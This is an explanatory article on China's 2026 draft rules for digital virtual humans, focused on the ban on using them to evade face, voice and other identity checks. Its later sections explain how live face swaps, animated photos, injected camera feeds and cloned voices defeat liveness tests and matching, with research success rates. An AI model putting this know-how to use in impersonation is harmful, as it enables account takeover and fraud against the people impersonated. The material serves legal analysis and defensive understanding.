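# China's proposed ban on using digital humans to evade biometric identity checks

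## The draft rules and the identity checks they protect

On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the government's internet regulator, published a draft regulation called the Measures for the Management of Digital Virtual Human Information Services. It accepted public comments until 6 May. The draft covers "digital virtual humans", or digital humans, which are computer-made figures with a human appearance that host livestreams, answer customers or show visitors round a museum. Most of the draft concerns labels, consent, content and the protection of children, but one security provision would forbid anyone to use a digital human to get past a face scan, a voice check or another test of identity. This evasion ban would protect the identity checks that banks, payment apps and social media platforms use to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

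The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) both writes rules and enforces them. In Article 4 of a broader draft internet regulation, which it reopened for comment in July 2026, the CAC describes its job as coordinating network security across the country and policing online content (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知*, 2026). According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the authorities for telecommunications, public security, health, market regulation, media, film and copyright would support the work on digital humans, and local internet offices would apply the same standards in their regions.

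### What the draft contains

The draft has 27 articles in five chapters, according to China Media Group's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026), a state radio report. The chapters cover general provisions, the protection of rights, service standards, supervision and legal liability, and supplementary matters. The evasion ban is in the chapter on service standards, in a list of things nobody may do with a digital human.

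The CAC wants to promote digital humans as well as regulate them. Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes* quotes a clause under which their application "is encouraged in every field", alongside a promise of state support for research. Reuters' *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children* (2026) highlights a requirement for a prominent "digital human" label on all such content, a ban on building a figure from someone's personal information without consent, and a ban on "virtual intimate relationships" for anyone under 18. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* notes that the rules would apply to services offered to the public in China.

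The draft was one of several Chinese measures on human-like AI that spring. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, place it between rules for AI companions that form emotional bonds with users and a set of standards for humanoid robots. Five government departments issued the companion rules on 10 April. The draft covers the on-screen faces of digital humans, which fall between conversation and physical bodies.

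### What counts as a digital human

CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), by the lawyer Xiangxiang Ma, gives the draft's definition in English. A digital human is a virtual figure that exists in a non-physical world, made with computer graphics, digital image processing or AI and driven by either a real person or computation. It simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, an ability to interact or a personality.

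A shop's livestream presenter can be a person-driven digital human. A performer sits out of view while motion-capture equipment records their expressions and gestures, and software maps these onto the figure in real time, along with the speech. Viewers see a different face, but the performer sets the timing of its movements. Ai Wenwen, a guide that the National Museum of China created with the technology company Tencent, is computation-driven. According to Tsinghua University's *China sees wide application of digital humans*, Ai Wenwen introduces visitors to a collection of 1.4 million items and adds to its knowledge through machine learning.

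The definition requires a human appearance, which some coverage has made unclear. Biometric Update, for example, describes digital humans as, in effect, the personas of chatbots such as ChatGPT. A text-only chatbot does not simulate a human appearance, so the draft as worded does not cover it. Such a chatbot may still fall under the separate rules on AI companions, which Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes as covering "sustained emotional interaction" through text, images, audio and video.

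In *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a lawyer's guide for retailers, Huang ranks types of digital human by legal risk. The riskiest type is a person-driven, interactive, three-dimensional figure with a real person's likeness. Huang has advertising and celebrity contracts in mind, but a figure that has one person's face and responds as another person directs is also close to what an impostor would want for passing an identity check.

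### Who would have duties

The draft defines three roles. A service provider offers digital human services to the public, such as a website where customers can make their own avatars. A technical supporter supplies the technology behind the service, such as AI models, speech synthesis, motion capture or cloud computing. A service user uses the service to produce, copy or publish content. This term covers a brand that puts an avatar in its livestream, but not the shoppers who watch it.

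One company can hold more than one role. Huang expects most brands to be service users, but a retailer that offers avatar-making tools to its customers could become a service provider. CTILS goes further and counts businesses that deploy virtual customer-service staff as providers. The final text would have to settle which reading applies to this very common case.

Platforms that spread content also have duties, although CTILS leaves them out of its three categories. Huang names Douyin (the Chinese sister app of TikTok), the shopping sites JD.com and Tmall, WeChat's video channels and the social network Xiaohongshu. These platforms, along with providers and service users, would have to keep the "digital human" label on display throughout. This is why some commentators, including Du Cuilan, deputy director of China's national computer emergency response centre, count four responsible parties.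 Du adds in Wang (2026), *数字虚拟人治理有了可行性前瞻性方案*, a report for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, that service users would have the same responsibility as providers to disclose that a figure is digital, review content and respond to emergencies.

Yu Xun, a law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the draft deliberately emphasizes the responsibilities of service users. Yu told China Media Group that responsibility for complex technology used to rest with a few large companies, but cheap AI tools now let any ordinary person create and publish a digital human. CTILS objects that the draft gives the three roles broadly similar duties, so a supplier of basic infrastructure that never deals with the public faces much the same demands as a company that controls what the public sees.

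### What an identity check does

An identity check by face has two parts. In the first, called matching, software turns measurements of the face in a camera image into a string of numbers and compares it with one from a trusted record, such as the photograph on an identity card. The system accepts the person if the resulting similarity score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more people who merely look like the customer, but it also turns away more rightful customers who have aged or are standing in bad light. Voice matching works on the same principle, with a recording in place of the photograph.

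A good photograph of a customer also matches the customer's record, so matching alone doesn't show that the customer is present. Faces are harder to keep secret than passwords, since most people show theirs in public every day and many post them online, and nobody can change their face after someone has copied it. A second part of the check, liveness detection, therefore tests whether a live person is present at that moment. Some systems ask the person to blink, turn their head or read out a few digits. Others examine the image or sound for signs of a living source without asking the person to do anything.

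An impostor therefore has to present a face that both matches the victim's and appears to be live. The impostor's own face does not match, and a photograph of the victim is not live. A digital human modelled on the victim could in principle meet both requirements, since it has the victim's features and can move on request. That possibility explains why a regulation about avatars includes a clause about authentication.

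When someone unlocks a phone with their face, the phone compares the face with a record stored on it. In a remote check, a company receives the image over the internet from a device it does not control and compares it with a record held elsewhere. More is at stake in remote checks because they can open a new account, or restore access to an old one, for someone no employee ever meets.

People in China encounter biometric checks in everyday services. Zhang (2024), in *安全摄像头的探索与实践*, a presentation for an industry alliance on trusted authentication, lists services that use the alliance's technology: the payment app Alipay, the national rail ticketing service 12306, China Construction Bank, the Bank of Communications, China Eastern Airlines and the retailer Suning. The alliance reports that more than 1.6 billion phones support its specification. This figure covers fingerprint as well as face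 checks, many of them done on the phone itself, so it indicates the reach of biometric checks in general, not the number of remote face checks.

Chinese law also requires social media platforms to verify users' identities before they may post. The result is a real-name account, an online account tied to a verified legal identity, which lets its holder do things such as publish posts and sell goods. An account in someone else's name is more valuable to a fraudster, who can use it to deceive buyers or collect money while the records identify someone else. The fraudster can also sell the account, since it has already passed its identity check.

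The CAC appears to have had this trade in mind. CGTN reports the evasion ban together with a ban on using virtual personas to register or trade accounts illegally. In China Media Group's report, Liu Xiaochun, who directs a centre for internet law at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also links the two, citing the evasion of face and voice checks and the registration of rule-breaking accounts as an example of misuse. The draft would also rely on identity checks for enforcement, so digital humans that can defeat those checks would weaken it. According to CTILS, providers who discover illegal activity on their services would have to respond with measures that include "dynamic identity verification".

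### The reasons officials gave

According to an analysis on the CAC's website, quoted by Reuters, the draft fills a gap in governance. The analysis described digital humans as no longer "merely an issue of industry norms" but a problem for cyberspace security and the public interest.

*Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026), published in China Daily, quotes a commentary in which Du Cuilan called digital humans "highly deceptive and realistic." Du feared that people would use them to spread rumours, incite crime and push others into spending money. In *Guangming Daily*, Du also warned that avatars that diagnose patients or recommend shares could harm people's health or lose them their savings.

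Li Qiangzhi, of the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told the same newspaper that the risk has four parts. Digital humans confuse people about whom they are dealing with, which helps false advertisers and telephone fraudsters. They influence behaviour less visibly than ordinary advertisements do. They turn personality into a commodity, which raises questions of dignity. And so many companies are involved in each one that it can be unclear who is responsible, which is the argument for defining roles. Sun Mingxi, a vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, emphasised realism and said the draft was aimed at two problems, figures that people mistake for someone real and disorderly content.

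These arguments come from supporters. Du and Li Qiangzhi work for state bodies, Sun is a judge, and none of them offered figures on how often the harms occur. Their reasons also support the rest of the draft better than the evasion ban, because nearly all of those reasons concern people misled by a digital human. In an identity check, an impostor uses a digital human to get past software, and the victim may not be watching. A "digital human" label can warn viewers, but it doesn't protect someone whose face an impostor is showing to a bank's software. Of the experts in these reports, only Liu addressed that situation directly.

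### Still a draft

The draft appears not to have become law by December 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, changed its status to "processing consultation" when comments closed on 6 May. In an article for the business newspaper Yicai on 5 August, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, the legal scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University was still urging the government to put the draft into effect soon (Chen, 2026). No final version or revised wording of the evasion ban has come to light since then, but the August article is the last firmly dated evidence, and the draft could have been adopted later.

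The companion rules moved faster than the digital human draft. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) opened them for comment on 27 December 2025. The final version followed about fifteen weeks later, on 10 April 2026, and took effect on 15 July. When Chen wrote, the digital human draft had already been waiting more than fifteen weeks. The delay alone is weak evidence about its prospects, since the CAC sometimes revises a draft and consults again, as it did with the broader internet regulation in July 2026.

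The evasion ban binds nobody until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopts a final text, but other rules are already in force. Mondaq, a legal news service, describes the draft as extending existing Chinese law on synthetic media, AI-generated content and personal information to avatars. The synthetic-media rules, the CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023.

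## What the ban forbids, element by element

Biometric Update has the fullest available wording of the evasion ban, in English. It quotes the draft as outlawing the use of a digital human to "evade facial recognition, voice recognition, or other identity authentication mechanisms." The official Chinese sentence was not available for comparison, so any conclusion that depends on a single word of this version is provisional. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, paraphrases the ban more loosely as "using virtual humans to bypass identity verification systems".

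The article number is uncertain too, though Article 11 is most likely. Huang, the lawyer who wrote the guide for retailers, places the draft's rules against illegal content and activities in Articles 11, 12 and 18, and its rules on labels and data in Articles 13 and 14. Huang's summary begins with prohibitions, such as those on false advertising and telephone fraud, and ends with a weaker duty to resist material such as sexual innuendo and gore. If the summary follows the order of the articles, the prohibitions would be in Article 11. But Huang does not mention the evasion ban, so grouping it with these prohibitions is an inference.

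### Who the ban binds

The ban probably applies to everyone, because it targets conduct and the person most likely to break it is an individual impostor with no company or platform. China Media Group reports that the draft's consent rule covers all organisations and individuals. The CAC's rules on AI companions are narrower, and their list of forbidden activities applies to service providers, according to Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

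If the ban binds only the three roles the draft defines, it would apply to the impostor only if he or she counts as a service user. The commentaries differ on whether individuals can be service users. Huang describes service users as organisations, while CTILS translates the definition as "organizations or individuals". The CTILS version is more plausible, because the law professor Yu Xun praised the draft for recognising that any ordinary user can now create a digital human.

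Fraud often involves several people, and the ban as quoted does not specify which of them has "used" the digital human. One person may make the fake face, another may show it to the camera, and a third may pay for the result. Chen, the Nankai University legal scholar, reads the draft as making whoever operates the figure ultimately responsible. On that reading, the person at the camera is liable. The liability of the maker and the paying customer is less clear, unless the CAC treats them as having used the figure through someone else.

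### Software that nobody offers to the public

The draft may not cover people who run digital-human software privately. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026) describes it as applying to organisations and individuals that provide internet information services to the public in China through digital humans. An impostor who makes a fake face on a home computer provides no such service and may not use one.

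The ban more likely covers only what people do through digital human services, not what anyone does with a digital human from any source. A scope clause normally governs the articles that follow it, and the draft's title concerns "information services". Liu Xiaochun, the internet law scholar, told China Media Group that the draft deals with people who break the law "through digital human services". Huang likewise writes that the *services* may not be used for fraud. Biometric Update's wording still allows the broader reading, since it mentions digital humans and not digital human services.

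If the narrower reading is right, the ban misses many of the people it seems meant to stop. China National Radio's *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！* (2026), a report on a court case in Hangzhou, notes that face-swapping attacks used to require a professional gang but now require only open-source tools and a phone. The CAC's synthetic-media rules would not obviously fill the gap, because Article 2 of those rules also applies them to providing internet information services.

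The gap is smaller where an attacker sells to others. The two defendants in Hangzhou took money to pass real-name checks for other people. A business like that, open to any customer, could count as a service to the public even though its operators would never register it as one.

The draft's scope depends on where the public being served is located, and the ban does not specify whose identity checks it protects. The draft would therefore cover a customer in China who used a Chinese avatar service to deceive a foreign bank, but it might not cover a fraudster abroad who used a foreign tool against a Chinese bank.

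### What "evade" requires

The ban requires an act, using a digital human, and an aim, evading an identity check. On the most natural reading, someone who shows a fake face to a bank's app to get past its check has met both requirements, whether or not the app accepts the face. A narrower reading would require success, because someone who fails a check has not evaded it. Liu's Chinese paraphrase is equally ambiguous, since it uses *raoguo* (绕过), "to go round".

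If the ban covered only successful evasion, the CAC could not act on failed attempts, where the evidence is often better. A bank that detects a fake face has a record of the attempt, while a successful evasion may stay hidden until the victim complains.

It is not entirely clear what intention the ban requires. The user might have to intend to pass as someone else, or only to get through the check without doing what it requires. Accidents should fall outside the ban on either reading. A livestreamer whose avatar software is still running when an app requires a face scan has not used the avatar *to* evade anything.

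The ban on using digital humans to "evade facial recognition" probably covers fooling an identity check rather than hiding from a camera, though the English phrase can mean either. The words "or other identity authentication mechanisms" make face and voice recognition two examples of authentication, in which a person claims an identity and a system tests the claim. People make no such claim when they cover their faces near a surveillance camera that scans a crowd, or when they stream as a cartoon-like avatar for privacy.

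### Which checks the ban protects

"Voice recognition" is ambiguous in Chinese. Liu's word for voice, *yuyin* (语音), literally means "speech", and engineers normally use "*yuyin* recognition" for software that turns speech into text. Their term for identifying a speaker uses *shengwen* (声纹), "voiceprint". If the draft uses the same word as Liu, the reference to authentication shows that it means checks on who is speaking. The term could also cover a liveness test that asks a customer to read out digits, because the software has to recognise the words too.

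"Other identity authentication mechanisms" covers checks made by people as well as by software, since nothing in the quoted wording requires a machine to make the decision. A bank employee who compares a customer's face on a video call with an identity card is authenticating identity, and so is a helpdesk that restores access to an account after a conversation with its owner. Passwords and text-message codes also authenticate identity, but a digital human is of little use against them unless it persuades a person to reset or reveal them.

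An age check authenticates identity if it compares the user with a named adult's record. Software that only estimates from a face whether the user looks over 18 does not establish who the user is, so it falls outside the phrase.

The quoted wording would apply however little is at stake. It would cover using an avatar to pass an identity check for a bank transfer or to clock in for work through a face-scanning app.

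### Six cases

The verdicts below assume that the person used a digital human service offered to the public in China, as the scope clause requires.

| Case | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A still photo animated to blink | Yes |
| A live face swap | Probably |
| A cloned voice with no image | No, on the literal definition |
| A face swap that deceives a person on a video call | No, unless the call is itself an identity check |
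| A consenting person's own digital double | Unclear |
| A security tester's authorised attack | Unclear |

A plain photograph is not a digital human because it has a human appearance but no voice, behaviour or ability to interact. Software that makes it nod and blink gives it behaviour, and one such feature is enough because the definition joins its list of features with "or". Huang's classification of digital humans supports counting a finished clip as well, even though nothing drives the figure at the moment of the check. The classification includes figures that cannot interact and figures that follow preset logic, and it treats short videos as a normal use of the technology.

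The defendants in Hangzhou animated photographs in this way to log in to strangers' shopping accounts. The ban would not cover replaying a genuine recording of the victim to the camera, because it doesn't simulate anyone, even though it could harm the victim just as much.

In a **live face swap**, the impostor's movements control another person's face on the screen. The definition includes figures that a real person controls, and CTILS mentions face-swapping among the abuses that the draft's chapter on rights addresses.

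It is unclear how much of the picture has to be virtual. A livestream avatar is entirely computer-generated, but in a face swap the neck, clothes and room may be real. A regulator would probably treat the swapped face as the digital human, since that is the part the bank's software compares with its record. A filter that reshapes the user's own face is harder to classify, because the definition sets no threshold for how much a real person's image must be altered before it counts as a virtual figure.

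The ban and the definition of a digital human fit together worst on cloned voices. The ban names voice recognition, but the Chinese definition that China Media Group gives requires a digital human to simulate human outward appearance (*waimao*, 外貌) and lists voice as one of several optional features. The noun at the end of the definition, *xingxiang* (形象), also means an image or figure. A cloned voice on a telephone line has no appearance, so it is not a digital human.

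The reference to voice recognition does not prove that the CAC meant to include cloned voices on the telephone, because it has a use without them. A talking digital human may face a check that tests both face and voice. A fraudster may also play the voice of an existing digital human alone, which the ban arguably covers because the voice belongs to a figure with a face.

Other Chinese rules also reduce the need to stretch the definition. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI regulation, lists speech generation and virtual-person generation as separate techniques covered by the synthetic-media rules. So the CAC already treated a synthetic voice and a virtual person as different things in 2022. If it wants the evasion ban to cover telephone checks, the simplest remedy would be to name synthetic voices in the final text.

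**The deceived person.** A fraudster might imitate a friend's face on a video call to persuade someone to send money. This doesn't evade an authentication mechanism, because a person's ordinary ability to recognise a friend isn't one. Huang reports that the draft separately forbids using digital humans for telephone and online fraud.

The ban applies if someone uses a digital human on a call with a bank employee whose task is to verify the customer. The case is less clear when a company requires its accountant to confirm large payments with a manager by video. The ban arguably applies if the company's written procedure makes the call an identity check, but it doesn't apply if the accountant called only for reassurance.

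The evasion ban, as quoted, has no exception for people who consent to the use of their digital double. Performers already license such doubles. *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题* (Sun, 2026), a *Legal Daily* report, describes performers signing agreements that limit what their AI doubles may perform and sell. Article 7 of the draft separately requires specific consent for using sensitive personal information, such as facial features, to build a digital human. Neither kind of permission refers to identity checks.

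Suppose a performer lets an assistant use their digital double to pass the face check on the performer's bank account. Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told China National Radio that a face check establishes both that the person is the one expected and that the person is alive. The double has the expected face, but it passes as alive only by deception. If "evade" means defeating any part of the check, the assistant has broken the ban. The assistant may have broken it even if "evade" means only passing as someone else, because the assistant is acting under the performer's identity.

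It is least certain whether the ban covers account holders who use their own digital doubles, perhaps because they find the head movements difficult. They deceive no one about their identity. If the bank agreed to accept a double, they would be following its procedure and evading nothing. Without that agreement, the broader meaning of "evade" would cover them, even though they only misrepresented being in front of the camera.

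Companies test identity checks by attacking them. A People's Daily Online commentary on the Hangzhou case, *“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (2026), urged platforms to do this with highly realistic AI fakes, and regulators to promote the sharing of attack samples. The quoted words forbid using a digital human to get past a face scan and contain no exception for research or security, so they apply even to an authorised tester.

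The tester's best defence is that using a digital human against a check with its operator's permission is not evasion. A regulator would very likely accept this because the testing is so useful, but the text does not mention permission. The defence also would not cover an independent researcher who looks for weaknesses without asking the bank first. The rules on AI companions provide for "sandbox" platforms, controlled settings in which companies can try out their systems, so the CAC has a model for an explicit exception.

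The draft's scope clause may not cover a tester who builds the fake face with in-house software, even though it covers a colleague who does the same job with a commercial avatar service.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and illicit accounts

Biometric Update's description of digital humans as "AI chatbots" fits the evasion ban poorly, because a chatbot without a face cannot pass a face scan. The companion rules can cover text-only chatbots. Xinhua's list of the activities they forbid includes encouraging self-harm, extracting secrets and manipulating users' emotions. None of the listed activities concerns identity checks, although the list ends with a general clause on other illegal acts.

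The same article also claims that the ban "clearly targets the spread of deepfakes", which is closer to the text but still inexact. A deepfake usually copies a real person without permission. The ban requires neither a copy nor a lack of permission, so it would also cover an invented face that someone uses with a forged identity card to open an account. In another respect, the ban is much narrower than the claim suggests. A fake video of a politician can spread to millions of viewers without being used in an identity check, so it would fall under the draft's rules on consent, labels and rumours rather than the evasion ban.

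Liu's reading better explains the purpose of the evasion. Liu gave China Media Group this example of misuse, translated from Chinese: "getting round face and voice authentication, registering rule-breaking accounts". The comma could separate two offences, or two steps of one offence in which the first leads to the second. Two offences are more likely, because CGTN reports the illegal registration and trading of accounts as a separate item in the draft.

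The difference matters for accounts that already exist. If the ban covered evasion only as a step towards registration, it would not apply to a fraudster who logged in to a stranger's account or moved money out of it. The wording that Biometric Update quotes has no such limit, and the Hangzhou case shows why one would be a mistake. The defendants sold false real-name verification, the trade Liu had in mind, but they also broke into shopping accounts that their owners had registered properly.

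## How synthetic faces and voices get past identity checks

In a remote face check, software analyzes images sent from a phone or computer that the bank does not control. It does this in stages, each relying on an assumption that was fairly safe when copying a face meant printing a photograph or making a mask. AI-generated video can make all of these assumptions false.

In commercial services, an app records a photo or short video and sends it to a verification service, according to Li, Wang and colleagues' *Seeing is Living?* (2022). The service tests for liveness, may look for signs of AI generation, and then compares the face with a reference picture. New customers often also photograph an identity document. In the workflow in Kantara's *Deepfake Points of Attack in Remote Identity Verification*, software compares the selfie with that document, data the company already holds, or both.

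According to *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025), the system accepts the person only if matching and liveness detection both succeed.

| Stage | Assumption | How a synthetic face breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The images show what was in front of the lens | Software supplies images that no lens recorded |
| Liveness detection | Only a living person can move on request | Generated video can do so too |
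| Matching | Only the customer has the customer's face | A copy made from a photograph has it as well |
| Decision | The live person and the matching face belong together | The impostor does the moving, and the face is the victim's |

Identity checks rely on the assumption that the customer is present if both the face match and the liveness test succeed. During a live face swap, both can succeed while the customer is somewhere else.

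### Why a stolen photograph matches

Engineers call the string of numbers that matching software makes from a face a feature vector. It usually has a few hundred entries. A neural network learns to produce these vectors so that two pictures of one person give similar numbers and pictures of different people do not. The software then scores how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A common score, which Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues (2025), in *Face Deepfakes*, use in their experiments, is cosine similarity:

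similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

Suppose vectors have only three numbers and a bank's record of a customer is (2, 1, 2). The customer takes a new selfie, which gives (2, 2, 1). The top of the fraction is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. Both vectors have a length of 3, so the bottom is 9 and the score is 8/9, or 0.89. If the threshold is 0.4, the bank's software accepts the selfie because the score is higher.

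| Image | Vector | Score against the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's new selfie | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | Match |
| A stranger's selfie | (−2, 1, 2) | 0.11 | No match |
| A photo of the customer copied from social media | (1, 2, 2) | 0.89 | Match |

The copied photo scores as high as the selfie because the calculation uses only the face. It doesn't factor in who took the picture, when they took it, or who is holding the phone.

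A score means little without the threshold of the system that produced it. Fernando and colleagues give thresholds ranging from 0.167 to 0.409 for four face matchers, each set at the level where the matcher would wrongly accept 1% of strangers. A score of 0.3 would pass with only two of the four.

Good commercial systems are far stricter than that. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 16 of them in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which compared selfies with identity documents. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that 1,632 volunteers took part and that the system with the fewest false matches confused two people 26 times in nearly 8 million comparisons, or about once in 300,000.

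Performance varied between systems, however. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three systems failed to recognise rightful users more than half the time. The median system also made 11 times as many false matches when the two people being compared were demographically similar.

In all these false matches, the software mistakes one person for another. A stolen photograph shows the right person, so even a matcher that is excellent at telling people apart should accept it. Zhang Xiaohan, the Fudan University researcher, told China National Radio that most AI attackers can obtain an original photo of the victim, which is enough to get through matching. If the software compares faces with the portrait on an identity card, someone who has stolen the card already has the reference picture.

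An impostor may also falsify the reference image that the selfie is compared with. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* includes feeding in a false image of an identity document in its definition of an injection attack. If the document and the selfie show the same invented face, they match, although no such person exists. Comparing the selfie with an official record instead would close that gap, because the invented person has no record.

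A moving face is harder to fake than a still one because the victim's features must stay consistent from one frame to the next. To measure how well fakes do this, Fernando and colleagues took videos of 36 people from a public collection, made fakes with two face-swapping methods and three methods that animate a face, and ran them through five face-matching systems. At the strictest threshold, which should let in one stranger in 10,000, the systems accepted between 83% and 100% of the fakes from the better face-swapping method and between 8% and 95% of those from the weaker one.

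Raising the threshold helped mainly against poor fakes. With one matcher, moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest cut the acceptance rate from 80% to 10% for the weaker swaps, but only from 95% to 83% for the better ones. The experiment used research software and tested matching alone, so these figures don't measure how often the swaps would fool a bank. They do suggest that a check stops good fakes about as well as its liveness detection does.

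### Why nodding and blinking stopped working

Asking users to nod or blink was a sensible defense against photographs. A printed picture can't do either, and a recording of the victim works only if it shows the requested movements. Li and colleagues note that such footage is hard to find. When the app chooses the movements at random, the impostor can't know in advance which ones the recording needs to show.

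Tests that ask the user to say digits or perform actions establish only that a face spoke or moved as instructed, not whose face it was, even though they look more demanding than tests that only examine an image.

Wei Jiaqi, a senior expert at Tianyi Security Technology, told *Science and Technology Daily* in October 2026 that AI can turn one photo into a highly realistic moving face and simulate the actions an identity check requires. Wei concluded that a check based on movements alone was no longer enough, but did not conclude that face recognition had failed.

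The two main techniques are face reenactment and face swapping. Face reenactment makes a picture of the victim copy the movements in another video. Face swapping takes a video of the impostor, or of anyone else making the right movements, and replaces the face with the victim's. In both cases the victim's face follows a real person's movements, which is why the result can look natural.

Random instructions stop clips prepared in advance, which cannot respond to them, but not an impostor using a live face swap, as *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) explains. When the app asks the user to turn left, the impostor turns left, and the victim's face turns left in the video.

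Li and colleagues found this weakness some years ago when they tested liveness services from six leading vendors. Random digits and random actions added only marginal security, and most of the services did not look for deepfakes at all. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, concludes that leading services often care more about whether an action is performed correctly than whether the video's source is authentic. The survey relies on the same experiments, so it is not separate evidence. Vendors have also had four years to respond, and one had already told the researchers that it was working on deepfake detection.

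Some apps use light instead of movement. The phone's screen flashes a sequence of colours, and the camera checks whether the face reflects them. The sequence changes each time, so an earlier recording will not match it. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) describes a version developed by Zhang Kehuan's team that also analyses the time between the flash and its reflection. The team designed it to block moving images of a face on a flat surface, such as a video playing on another screen.

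Multimodal AI models, which process images and video as well as text, have improved greatly over the past two years. Zhang Xiaohan believes AI-generated video can now do well at all the common face-check tests, including nodding, shaking the head, opening the mouth and reflecting red, yellow, blue and green light.

Zhang gave no success rates, and the coloured-light claim is the least certain part of the account. A test that measures delay could still catch a fake whose reflections look plausible but appear too late. Zhang also said only that some systems fail to stop AI video on their servers. A large bank's system may run further tests on the same video that a shopping app's does not.

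### In front of the camera or behind it

In a presentation attack, the impostor shows a fake face to a genuine camera, on paper, on a screen or as a mask. In an injection attack, the impostor feeds images into the system in place of the camera's signal. The example of injection in NIST's list of threats to identity checks is a fake video feed that impersonates a real person.

Defences against presentation attacks look for signs that the camera is filming a fake object. A screen may show a pixel pattern or glare, paper is flat and has edges, and a mask has the wrong texture. An injected video bypasses the camera, so there is no screen, paper or mask to detect.

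The same holds for forged documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, notes that an injected image may bypass every assumption about the physical material, rephotographing it and the camera's sensor. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) adds that realistic face swaps have made traditional presentation-attack defences less effective against injected video. An injected face may still contain flaws from the AI that made it, such as flicker or a visible seam, but finding them requires a different kind of detector.

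A good result against presentation attacks is therefore little evidence that a system can stop injection. Results against presentation attacks also vary widely. RIVR tested 18 liveness systems against them, six that asked the user to do something and 12 that did not. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only four of the 18 kept the share of accepted attacks within the organisers' limit. One accepted no attacks but turned away about 6% of genuine users. Two others accepted 1.7% and 3.3% of attacks.

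Firc and colleagues tested injection by feeding face-swapped video into their own system, which prompted users to make random gestures and searched the images for signs of AI generation. Six volunteers completed 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with a live face swap that gave them the face of one of 24 other people. The system accepted two of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

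These numbers are encouraging for defenders, but the test was small. With only two successful attacks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to nearly 10%. The researchers excluded sessions that ran out of time and did not record how many. Their impostors also used existing face-swapping software unmodified, whereas a fraud gang could study a particular check and adapt to it. The system combined two defences, so the result does not show that checks relying on movement alone work.

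Firc and colleagues used error measures from the international standard for testing presentation-attack detection, but they note that the standard does not cover injection, the kind of attack they ran. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a strong result under that standard without having tested for injection.

Zhang Xiaohan gave two reasons why injection is hard to stop. One is that an app can rely on the camera's signal only if the phone protects it from tampering, and some cheap phones cannot guarantee this. Neither can jailbroken phones, whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions.

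The other reason is that the most thorough analysis takes computing power and time, so a service may find it hard to run it on every request. Nearly all requests come from genuine customers, so the service would spend most of those resources examining people who are no threat. An impostor needs resources only for his or her own attempts. This imbalance would remain even with a very accurate detector.

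As worded, the proposed ban applies to anyone who uses a digital human to evade facial recognition, whether they show the fake to the camera or inject it in place of the camera's signal. The method matters more for proof, because an injected fake leaves no mask or printed picture for investigators to seize.

### What changes with a voice

A voice check, known as speaker verification, scores vectors in the same way, comparing a new sample with a stored voiceprint. The score should depend on what stays constant in a person's voice, not on the words spoken.

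An old recording of a customer matches the customer's voice, much as a stolen photograph matches the face. The traditional defense is to ask the speaker for something the recording is unlikely to contain, such as a random series of digits. Synthetic speech gets around this defense in two ways. Text-to-speech software reads any typed text in the victim's voice. Voice conversion, like a face swap, starts with the impostor's own speech and makes it sound like the victim while keeping the words.

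*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports that both techniques can deceive human listeners as well as software, often with very little of the victim's speech. The impostor can play the fake voice into a microphone or feed it directly into the call. A telephone bank is even more vulnerable than an app because it has no software of its own on the caller's handset.

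Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured the effect on Mandarin speech. The team, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese online bank WeBank, chose 25 men and 25 women from a public speech collection. They used 20 minutes of each person's speech to train three open-source cloning systems, and each system produced 20 minutes of fake speech per person.

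The researchers set the threshold of their speaker verification model so that it would wrongly accept only 0.01% of other people.

| Cloning method | Share of fakes accepted | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech, system A | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Text-to-speech, system B | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

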